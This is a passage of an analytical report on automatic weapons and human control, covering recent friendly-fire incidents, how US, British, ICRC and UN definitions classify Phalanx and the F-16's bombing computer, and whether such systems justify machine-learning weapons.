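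Press reports soon suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a Patriot battery, had shot down the F-15E aircraft over Kuwait. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays this claim from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. According to Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances*, neither government had confirmed which weapon was responsible, though damage to one aircraft was consistent with a missile hitting it from behind. If a pilot fired, we can learn little from the case about supervising an automatic air-defence system. New Lines Magazine used the shootdown to warn about AI, but conceded that the cause might not emerge soon.

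A Patriot missile probably harmed people in Bahrain on 9 March, when an explosion damaged homes and injured 32 civilians. The Bahraini and US governments blamed an Iranian drone, according to Reuters' *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). But Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, found no drone debris and concluded that an exploding Patriot interceptor, probably American-operated, caused most of the damage. The battery was not firing at a friendly aircraft, and its mode is unknown. An air-defence weapon can hurt the people beneath it even when its crew has chosen the right target, as happened when wreckage killed a man aboard the USS Antrim.

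On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that CENTCOM, in a preliminary assessment, blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon has adopted "incorrect targeting" to replace "friendly fire". The new term could suggest a technical fault, but the investigation is still open, and CENTCOM has not explained how the other aircraft's crew came to target the F-16.

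## How do military policy and international talks classify these weapons?

Under US policy, Phalanx in automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon because its computer selects the target. In manual mode, it counts as semi-autonomous. The F-16's bombing computer is also semi-autonomous, if the policy covers it. Under Britain's former military doctrine, both systems would have counted as "automated" rather than autonomous. The text that governments agreed at the United Nations in September 2026 may cover Phalanx even in manual mode.

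### The American definitions

The US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was issued in 2012 and replaced by a new version in 2023. Both versions classify a weapon mainly by who selects its targets.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can also do this, but it is designed to let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its computer can still find, track, identify and rank possible targets and choose when to fire.

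*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, describes these categories as three levels of autonomy. It roughly equates "semi-autonomous" with a human in the loop and "operator-supervised" with a human on the loop. But the directive classes operator-supervised weapons as one type of autonomous weapon, so a gun that selects its own targets is autonomous even if a sailor can stop it.

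### Does the directive cover the F-16's bombing computer?

Both versions of the directive exclude "unguided munitions". The bombs the F-16 drops in its computed modes are usually unguided, so on the simplest reading the directive does not apply to them.

However, Phalanx's bullets are unguided too. If the exclusion covered every system that fires unguided munitions, the directive's special provision for defending ships would not apply to Phalanx, the Navy's most common close-in gun. The exclusion makes more sense if it covers only the bomb or bullet and leaves the machine that aims it within the directive. The stated purpose of the 2023 version supports this reading because it includes armed platforms "operated by onboard personnel", such as fighters.

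On that reading, CCRP and dive-toss are semi-autonomous, because the pilot selects the target and the computer times the release. The directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the tasks that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. The experimental F-16 that flew its own attacks in the 1980s would also have been semi-autonomous, since the pilot locked the sensor onto the target.

CCIP is harder to classify. It normally only predicts where the bomb will land, and the pilot aims and releases it. Aiming is not on the directive's list of tasks, although the list is not meant to be complete. "Aiming aid" describes CCIP better than "semi-autonomous weapon", except when the impact point is too low to appear on the display and the computer delays the release.

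The 2023 version of the directive left the exclusion for unguided munitions unchanged but reworded the text on guided ones. The 2012 version covered guided munitions that could "independently select and discriminate targets". The 2023 version covers those "capable of automated target selection", which seems like a lower bar because the weapon no longer has to tell one kind of target from another. The new version also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, but that exclusion probably doesn't cover the bombing computer, which is part of an armed aircraft.

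Classifying the F-16's bombing computer as semi-autonomous would have little effect beyond applying the directive's general rules on testing, training and controls, because semi-autonomous weapons do not need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials. One of the 2023 rules requires controls to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This rule should make engineers examine designs like the F-16's release button, which drops a bomb in one mode and fires a missile in another.

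Both versions also exclude mines, as well as munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided weapons. The directive would therefore not cover the laser-guided bomb that killed four Canadian soldiers at Tarnak Farm. It would not cover a landmine either, even though no person selects the landmine's victim. The directive's scope is a poor guide to which weapons are dangerous, or even to which ones act without a person.

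### Phalanx in each mode

In automatic mode, Phalanx meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. The crew sets the speed limits and switches the gun on, but under the directive this does not count as selecting the targets in advance. The directive defines a specific target group as a discrete one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. "Anything flying fast towards this ship" is a general class of targets, which does not qualify.

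The gun is operator-supervised because its design includes a way for the crew to stop it. The definition concerns what the designers provided and sets no minimum reaction time. A strict reader could still question the classification, since the definition also requires that the operator be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. When USS El Paso's gun fired again at a falling drone in 1989, the crew had a few seconds at most to stop the burst that killed an officer on another ship.

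Manual mode is semi-autonomous because a person gives the command to fire. This was clearest in the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, which defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. In 2023 the Pentagon changed the word to "identification", which could describe what the computer does when it picks out a contact and recommends firing. But the directive still allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify possible targets as long as the operator decides which ones to engage, which suggests that manual mode remains semi-autonomous.

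In 1996, the gunnery officer on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri ordered its Phalanx gun to fire at a towed target, and the gun shot down the aircraft towing the target. The accident showed a weakness in the semi-autonomous category, which requires only that a weapon be "intended" to engage the target its operator chose, not that it actually do so.

The later version of Phalanx, which has an infrared camera, can belong to two categories at once. It is semi-autonomous against boats because an operator chooses them as targets, and autonomous against missiles because the computer can switch the gun to them by itself.

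Just Security argues that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on how its owners choose to use it. Its example is the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril marketed as having an operator "on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, a person still had to approve each attack. This account is useful for describing how weapons are used in the field, but the Pentagon's approval process is stricter, because a weapon qualifies as semi-autonomous only if it has no autonomous mode. Phalanx would therefore keep the same classification even if a ship's captain always kept it in manual.

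### The exemption for defending ships and bases

The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

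Phalanx fits an exemption from this review. To qualify under the 2023 directive, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | Phalanx on a warship |
|---|---|
| An operator supervises it | The crew can stop the gun |
| It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people | It fires at missiles, aircraft and boats |
| It provides local defence | It protects its own ship at short range |
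| It intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks" | A missile may arrive within seconds, or several may arrive together |
| It defends an installation with personnel, or a platform with people aboard | The ship has a crew |

Manual mode is at its weakest against time-critical and saturation attacks. A time-critical attack leaves too little time for the usual human decisions, and a saturation attack uses so many weapons at once that people cannot deal with them one by one.

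The condition about targets protects people less than it seems to. The 2012 version allowed supervised weapons to select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version limits them to materiel, which in military usage includes aircraft and ships even when they have crews. The A-6E that the gun shot down in 1996 therefore counts as materiel, although two people were inside. The condition would stop the Navy from using the exemption for a gun that targets individual swimmers, but it does not protect a friendly pilot.

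C-RAM, the land version, also fits the exemption because it defends bases with personnel from rockets and mortar bombs. In 2023 the Pentagon widened the exemption to include networked defence, so the weapon can now be some distance from the base it protects. It also added a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against materiel targets. Unlike the original exemption, which made it easier to approve automatic weapons that save lives, the new one doesn't require a time-critical attack and can apply when only equipment is at risk.

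An exempt weapon does not need the senior review, but the other rules still apply. The military services have to test it realistically, train its operators and review whether it is legal. Officials should also document why the weapon qualifies, before development and again before it enters service. Commanders cannot use it outside the exemption's conditions without specific approval. If a commander wanted Phalanx to fire automatically at every boat leaving an enemy harbour, whether or not the boat was attacking, the exemption would not apply.

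Phalanx entered service 32 years before the first version of the directive, so the Navy did not need this exemption to adopt it. The exemption matters more for upgrades, because a modified version of an older autonomous weapon normally needs senior review if it has never had one, unless its intended use still meets the exemption's conditions.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive specified that the waiver did not cover the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that wording, but another part of it requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

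### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." It does not define this phrase. Just Security reports that, in a 2016 statement at the United Nations, the United States said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

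The phrase allows a captain to exercise judgement before Phalanx fires, by deciding whether to select automatic mode given the waters and the traffic around the ship. It does not require a person to approve each shot or to control the weapon continuously. Phalanx's automatic mode would break such a requirement.

The requirement still obliges people who authorise or operate a weapon to follow the laws of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Training must help operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do under realistic conditions, and the services must certify that operators have received it. The Army's drill-based Patriot training before 2003 probably would not have met that standard.

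Since 2023 the directive has also required a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The 2012 version had a similar rule about time but did not mention area. The area limit is relevant to Phalanx, whose stray bullets hit USS Missouri in 1991.

The directive does not require the lowest possible chance of a wrongful shot. In 2023 the Pentagon added an explanation that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still completing the mission, and that a weapon that never fires is not the goal. This is sensible, since a gun in standby could not protect USS Stark. But "acceptable" is as flexible as "appropriate", and the directive gives no number for either, so two commanders could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about using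 automatic mode in the Persian Gulf.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. According to Just Security, the memorandum's broader aim is to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and warfare. The deadline passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its policy.

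Just Security argues for clearer definitions in the directive instead of a complete rewrite. It points out that the directive does not explain how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, a weapon could search for and choose its own targets but still count as semi-autonomous.

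A clearer rule here would hardly affect Phalanx, whose targets already fall into a general class. Just Security also expects autonomy to spread across networks of connected machines, which would make definitions based on a single weapon harder to apply. This concern is more relevant to ships, because Phalanx is already part of such a network on many of them.

### British doctrine and the Red Cross

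British military doctrine from 2017 defined autonomy much more narrowly, reserving the word "autonomous" for a system that could understand a commander's higher-level intent and decide for itself how to achieve it. It called a system "automated" if it followed programmed rules and its output was therefore predictable. Both the F-16's bombing computer and Phalanx are automated by this definition, even when Phalanx selects a target and fires on its own.

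The British term "automated" fits Phalanx, since the gun follows fixed rules and does not understand its commander's intentions. But the term is a poor basis for regulation. The British definition reserves "autonomous" for weapons that understand intent, and no weapon in service in 2017 came close to that, so a government could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still field guns that fire without a person's command. Even a crew that knows a gun's rules perfectly may not be able to predict what it will do at sea, as the crew of USS Jarrett discovered when their Phalanx fired at a cloud of chaff.

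The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on what a weapon does without a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the report of a meeting the ICRC held with 20 states and 14 individual experts in March 2016, concerns autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", which means selecting and attacking targets. In its 2021 position, the ICRC describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something matching a general target profile. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. For Phalanx, this is mainly a contact's course and speed, so the gun counts as an autonomous weapon when it is in automatic mode. The F-16's computer has no target profile and only calculates a path to a place the pilot has chosen.

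The ICRC's proposals would not necessarily ban Phalanx. They would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. They would also be confined to situations without civilians nearby and require effective human supervision. Under these limits, a warship in mid-ocean could probably keep Phalanx in automatic mode, but doing so would be much harder to justify in a busy gulf with airliners overhead.

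### The definition from the United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 their group of experts agreed on a definition. Nearly 130 countries took part, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

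*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, analyses the wording of a definition of these weapons. The definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by the person operating it. The engagement must also happen "in a way that results in loss of life".

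That last phrase makes Phalanx hard to classify. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, and Phalanx can shoot down an aircraft with a crew, so counting it as a lethal autonomous weapon fits the wording better. Someone could argue that it isn't one, because it was built to stop missiles and destroying a missile normally kills nobody. Governments that own such guns have a reason to prefer that reading.

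The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' earlier working draft from December 2025, avoided this difficulty by leaving death out of the main definition. A separate note explained that a weapon could still qualify if it was used without killing anyone, for example to destroy objects. The draft also specified that a weapon could qualify even if a person had set the parameters of its targets. As under the American directive, setting Phalanx's speed limits would therefore not have counted as the crew choosing the target.

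Because of its emphasis on capability, the definition may also cover Phalanx in manual mode, since the same gun can fire by itself once a switch is turned. EJIL: Talk! raises a related problem with networks. The December draft covered only "functionally integrated" combinations, whereas the September definition requires only that the parts be "operating together". On a ship, this could include a distant radar that supplies a track to the gun, and perhaps other sensors that could supply one. The chair of the talks maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing, but EJIL: Talk! questions this. Its reading seems right, because a radar can supply useful data to a gun that would work well without it.

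The F-16's bombing modes are easier to classify. The pilot selects the target in all of them, so they fall outside the definition. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explanation by the UN's disarmament office, gives the similar example of a camera system that uses AI to draw a person's attention to objects but cannot respond to them. The pipper doesn't even pick out objects.

The table shows how each definition probably applies. None of the four mentions the F-16 or Phalanx by name.

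| System and mode | US directive (2023) | Former British doctrine | ICRC | UN text (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, CCIP | Outside, or semi-autonomous at most | Automated | Not autonomous | Outside |
| F-16, CCRP and dive-toss | Semi-autonomous, if covered | Automated | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Phalanx, manual | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Not autonomous in this mode | Possibly inside, because the gun can also fire by itself |
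| Phalanx, automatic | Operator-supervised autonomous | Automated | Autonomous | Probably inside |

### The November 2026 review conference

Despite the agreed definition, the convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Decisions require consensus among the convention's 128 member states, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

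The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Switzerland's view is reasonable because the group can now write detailed rules, but the states that blocked a treaty this year can do so again in 2028.

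For now, the outcome of the talks changes nothing for existing ship defences. Even a binding agreement would probably leave the guns legal and restrict how navies use them. The December 2025 draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. For other weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of engagements. It also recommends that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and that its software not significantly change the mission's parameters by itself.

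Phalanx already meets the last of these recommendations because its rules are fixed. The others would mostly affect its crew. A navy might have to limit time in automatic mode, or require a captain to check for civilian aircraft before selecting that mode. The recommendation to keep weapons within a "defined perimeter" would be hard for Phalanx to meet because its stray bullets can travel far beyond its effective range.

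Governments could also exclude ship defences, since the December draft kept open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Close-in guns would be obvious candidates because many countries own them and their main targets are missiles. But excluding a whole type of weapon would also exempt a captain who leaves the gun in automatic mode under a busy air route, so limits on use would address the danger better.

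## Are these systems a sound precedent for weapons that use machine learning?

Phalanx is a tempting precedent for newer weapons because few people object to it. Even the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Bode and Watts quote and dispute this judgement in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of automation in air defence.

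Someone who wants to field a weapon that uses machine learning could build on that acceptance. In machine learning, engineers do not write the conditions for recognising a target. A computer instead adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers fit many examples. The argument from precedent has four steps:

1. Navies have used automatic fire for more than four decades.
2. The harm it has done has been tolerable.
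3. Weapons that use machine learning are similar in the ways that matter.
4. Governments can therefore accept them on the same terms.

Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, came close to making this argument in 2019. He said that many American weapons had contained artificial intelligence 15 or 20 years earlier, in the form it took then, and that the speed of modern threats left no alternative to using it. He was assuming that the old and new weapons are stages of one development, and that assumption is the part of the argument that most needs proof.

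### How much automatic fire has there been?

Navies have owned Phalanx for 46 years but have used its automatic mode for only part of that time, and they don't publish how many hours. The captain of USS Stark normally kept his ship's Phalanx in manual mode.

In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told Parliament that Phalanx was among the few weapons that could acquire their own targets, but that a person still had to authorise the weapon's release. This could mean that a person must authorise every burst, or that switching the gun to automatic counts as authorisation. On the first reading, the Royal Navy's experience is mostly of manual mode, while on the second it could include a good deal of automatic fire.

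Bode and Watts also acknowledge that armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret, so a weapon may have automatic functions that its crews rarely use. These systems are a real precedent, but there is less experience of using them automatically than their age suggests.

### Who has borne the risk?

In its known wrongful firings, Phalanx has killed one person and shot down one aircraft, whose crew survived. That is a small toll if the gun has saved even one ship. But the people at risk were mostly sailors and aircrew from the same navy or an allied one. They had chosen a dangerous profession and could expect some protection from safety zones and shared procedures. Families living near a road where a weapon is searching for military trucks have not agreed to take such a risk.

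The death toll is much higher if the precedent includes larger air defences. Bode and Watts examine the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 and two later cases. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard, and a Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020.

As far as anyone has established, people made the decision to fire in all three cases, so a defender of automatic fire can fairly argue that the cases are not evidence against it. But they also show that people supervising these systems have made terrible mistakes, so a promise that someone will be able to override the next weapon is less reassuring.

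### When a person makes the defence worse

The best argument for automatic fire is that people are sometimes too slow. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) shares the aim of protecting civilians but doubts that a person's approval always helps. She argues that whether a ship's defences work better with someone approving each shot is a question of fact. If they work worse, safety cannot be the reason for requiring that approval.

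The answer depends on the traffic around the ship as well as on the gun. Suppose that *F* harmless contacts would wrongly draw fire, and that *M* missiles attack. A person prevents a share *r* of the wrongful shootdowns, each of which would kill *w* people. But the delay lets through an extra share *d* of the missiles, each of which kills *m* people. Requiring approval saves lives overall if

*r* × *F* × *w* > *d* × *M* × *m*

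Suppose that requiring a person's approval to fire prevents half of the wrongful shootdowns but lets through one extra missile in five, and that each of those missiles kills 37 people, as many as died aboard the Stark. If the harmless aircraft are two-seat jets, requiring approval saves lives only when there are more than about seven of them for every missile. If they are airliners carrying 290 people, one for every 19 missiles is enough. The two rates are invented, but the example shows how the safer mode for the same gun and operator can be automatic in mid-ocean and manual in the Persian Gulf.

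Davidovic also argues that human oversight can be an illusion, even when operators have plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. In her example, an image-recognition system correctly identifies a target, but testers distrust it because something beside the target looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers then agree with the computer more often.

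The testers are right to agree in that case, but their approval now partly reflects how the developers designed the screen. The change could also be dangerous later if the object beside the target really is a school bus and the operator can no longer see it.

Her most controversial claim is that there is no important moral difference between choosing one enemy soldier on good evidence and telling a machine to attack anyone who fits an equally good description. Her example is a person in enemy uniform who approaches a friendly base through enemy territory with a rocket launcher.

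The weak point in this argument is the phrase "equally good", because a commander who writes the description in the morning cannot know that a soldier will drop the launcher and raise his hands in the afternoon, while someone watching that soldier can see it. Davidovic allows for this objection. She would keep the person wherever that works better, and she suggests that some weapons, such as killer robots using facial recognition, should perhaps not use AI at all.

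The argument from speed is much stronger, but it applies to fewer weapons. It justifies automatic fire at a missile seconds from a ship. A weapon searching for parked vehicles usually has minutes, so its makers would need another reason to leave out the human operator, such as an enemy jamming the radio link.

### The study of 28 air-defence systems

Bode and Watts argue that existing air defences have already set a bad precedent. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons such as Phalanx, 11 are longer-range systems such as Patriot, and six defend against ballistic missiles. For each one, they described what the computer does and how upgrades have changed it. Where they could find figures, they also recorded how quickly the system responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much control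 an operator can have. They then studied the shootdowns of the two friendly aircraft that Patriot hit in 2003 and of the three airliners.

Several close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper, reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Russia's longer-range S-400 needs nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. An operator judging 36 targets in ten seconds would have less than a third of a second for each.

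Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" because operators cannot deliberate at such speeds and because successive upgrades have taken away more of their work. The remaining job is both minimal and "impossibly complex", because the operator mostly watches but must know when to overrule the computer. They argue that the difference between approving a shot and having a brief chance to veto it can disappear in a fast attack.

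Their broadest claim is that this practice has lowered the accepted standard of human control. As armed forces bought and upgraded these weapons, they came to treat a small human role as appropriate, without announcing or openly debating the change. A treaty that requires human control could then have little effect, because governments would already have a weak idea of what control means.

One of their examples is an American law, in force since 1987, that forbids ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision". Nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, thinks the law has had little effect and that armed forces can comply by keeping little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

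The catalogue is better evidence of what these weapons can do than of how people use them. It draws on manufacturers' marketing, official fact sheets, press reports and earlier databases, and Bode and Watts warn readers to treat the entries as indicative. They also picked the five shootdowns because something had gone wrong, so the cases can show how supervision fails but not how often it fails.

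It is also hard to tell how much control people have lost. Bode and Watts describe Second World War gunners, who tracked aircraft by hand, as keeping meaningful control. But a gunner facing a diving aircraft had only seconds to decide whether it was hostile, and no computer to help.

The claim about a silent standard is hard to test, since almost any lack of protest could count as acceptance. There is also some evidence against it. Commanders restricted Patriot after the 2003 accidents, the Pentagon published conditions for automatic defences in 2012, and the definition that governments agreed on in September 2026 probably covers Phalanx. Still, Bode and Watts are right that the override has led people to accept these weapons too easily, since a sailor with a few seconds and no new information can do little with it.

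### What meaningful human control would require

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, partly to open a discussion about what it should mean. At a minimum, the phrase fairly clearly rules out a person pressing a button whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding what is happening.

Bode and Watts draw three elements from proposals published in 2019 and 2020. Designers can build limits into the weapon, such as the types of target it will accept. Commanders can restrict where and for how long it operates. The person using it must also have a real part in the decision to attack. Bode and Watts consider this last element decisive and set three conditions for it. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They must know enough about the situation around them. They must also be able to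 question the machine's choice, for instance by checking it against another source, and to stop the attack.

Phalanx's crew can meet the first condition, because the gun's main tests can be described in a paragraph. Whether they know enough about the situation depends on the traffic around the ship. In automatic mode, they can seldom question an individual choice before the gun fires.

Bode and Watts want international law to treat their conditions as hard limits. If read literally, the conditions could rule out automatic mode against the fast missiles that Phalanx was built to stop. It seems more workable to apply them to the captain's decision to select automatic, which can take several minutes. Bode and Watts would probably object that this moves control away from the particular attack, and that objection would be reasonable in a crowded gulf.

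A weapon can also require several human decisions and still leave the person dependent on the computer. Davidovic describes CODE, an American project in which one person supervises a group of drones. The person draws a box for them to search, confirms each target they find and approves the plan of attack. Drawing the box is a real decision, but confirming a target is a weaker safeguard if the person has only the drones' pictures and suggested classification to go on.

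### How learned recognition differs from Phalanx's rules

The table compares Phalanx with a hypothetical weapon that flies over an area and uses learned image recognition to find military vehicles.

| Point of comparison | Phalanx in automatic mode | Searching weapon with learned recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | A few written limits on course and speed | A pattern fitted to example images, which nobody can fully write down |
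| Area | Close to its own ship, though stray bullets go further | Potentially many square kilometres |
| Duration | As long as the crew leaves it on, with the off switch nearby | Possibly hours, perhaps out of radio contact |
| Civilians | Few in mid-ocean, many in a busy gulf | Often present, since roads and towns contain both kinds of vehicle |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Can be wrong, but engineers can trace the answer to a rule | Can be wrong with a high score and no clear reason |
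| Testing | Engineers can test each limit from both sides, then try whole scenarios | Engineers need large samples, and must test again after retraining |

The differences in area, duration and civilians come from how people use the weapon, not from machine learning. Harpy, an Israeli weapon that Davidovic describes, circles over a chosen area and attacks radars that are transmitting. It can find them by their signals without learned image recognition, but it still searches a wide area, and nobody approves the target.

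Engineers could also add learned recognition to Phalanx while leaving the gun fixed to the ship. If the new software could only block shots, for example at targets that looked like chaff, it could not cause a wrongful firing that the old rules would have prevented. But it might block a shot at a real missile.

The precedent therefore gives fair support to a machine-learning system that defends a crewed ship at short range, provided that it passes suitable tests. It gives very little support to a weapon that searches for vehicles or people to attack on land, because "the same terms" would have to include a limit to Phalanx's narrow job, which rules out such a search.

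Machine learning itself makes the most difference with unfamiliar inputs. Take a very simple recogniser that uses only speed. Its training examples are helicopters flying at 40 to 80 m/s and missiles flying at 250 to 300 m/s. From these it learns a formula for how missile-like a contact is:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*v* − 165) ÷ 15))

Here *v* is the contact's speed in metres per second, and *p* runs from 0 for a helicopter to 1 for a missile. At 80 m/s, *p* is about 0.003, and at 250 m/s it is 0.997. An airliner can also fly at 250 m/s, and the recogniser would give it the same 0.997, although the training examples contained no airliners. The high score means only that the airliner's speed is more like the missiles' than the helicopters', so it does not reveal that the airliner is neither.

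Phalanx could make the same mistake, but an engineer can predict it by reading the speed limits in its rules. The formula here is just as easy to read because it has only two learned numbers. A recogniser for camera images may have millions of learned numbers, most of which have no meaning that an engineer could check.

Machine learning makes testing more important and more laborious. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it wrongly accepts fewer than one harmless object in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without an error. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and engineers have to repeat much of the testing once they retrain the system. They can run many trials cheaply in simulation, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate.

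Learned recognition may still make fewer mistakes overall. Course and speed cannot distinguish an aircraft from the target it is towing, but a good image recogniser probably could. A navy might then have to choose between an old gun whose mistakes it can explain and a new one that makes fewer but stranger mistakes. The new gun could well be the better choice for a ship in mid-ocean. The choice is harder near civilians, because the average error rate may be a poor guide to whether the gun will recognise an unusual-looking bus.

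### Why readable rules still went wrong

The older weapons are not fully predictable. Their rules use sensor measurements, such as speed and course, while the crew wants to know whether a contact is hostile.

Engineers also make target profiles broad on purpose. As Bode and Watts explain, a very precise profile would miss a missile that flew a little slower than expected or came from an unusual angle. A broader profile matches that missile but also matches more harmless objects. Patriot's criteria for one class of missile were broad enough to include a British Tornado jet.

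(Bode and Watts write that engineers "trained" Patriot's targeting algorithm on a data set that was not specific enough. This makes it sound like machine learning. The British finding that they cite concerns classification criteria based on missiles from around the world, which fits rules that people wrote.)

Rules can also combine in ways nobody expected. Aboard the Vincennes, the computer gave the Iranian airliner a new track number, and the old number went to a Navy aircraft landing elsewhere. The captain did not know about the change, which may explain why he heard that the airliner was descending.

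Nobody can check every combination of conditions in advance. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take about 34 years. No operator could know all the rules either, although each one is readable. Patriot's battle management software has more than 3.5 million lines of code, which would fill 70,000 pages at 50 lines to a page, compared with 473 pages for the A-7E's software requirements.

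Readable rules are most useful after an accident, because engineers can find the condition that accepted the wrong object, change it and check what else the change affects. With a learned recogniser, they usually add examples and retrain it, which may correct the mistake but can also change the results in cases that worked before.

### The X-62A, an F-16 flown by learned agents

A modified F-16 now provides a well-documented example of machine learning in a combat aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses this two-seat aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, for research. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and its computers can also give control to AI agents, programs that have learned to fly largely by practising in simulation. By contrast, the experimental F-16 of the 1980s flew its attacks using formulas that engineers had written.

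The agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), an announcement by DARPA, the Pentagon agency that ran the programme. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Engineers retrained the agents daily and updated the aircraft overnight, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

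In September 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against a piloted F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then moving on to attacks and finally nose-to-nose passes. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes an officer as saying the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding. Two pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch to turn the agent off, but AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over.

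The Air Force and DARPA did not disclose who won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, told reporters that it was meant to show that the team could test such agents safely, according to Defense One (2024). An earlier agent had beaten a human pilot in all five fights in a simulator, but The Washington Times (2024) notes that nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The simulator wins were therefore weak evidence that an agent could fly safely alongside people.

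Because the agents change so often, the team does not try to prove from scratch that each one is safe. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the aircraft's "safety trip system" lets engineers revise an agent and fly it again within hours. Presumably the system takes control from an agent that exceeds set limits. The learned program could then change while the rules that constrain it stay the same.

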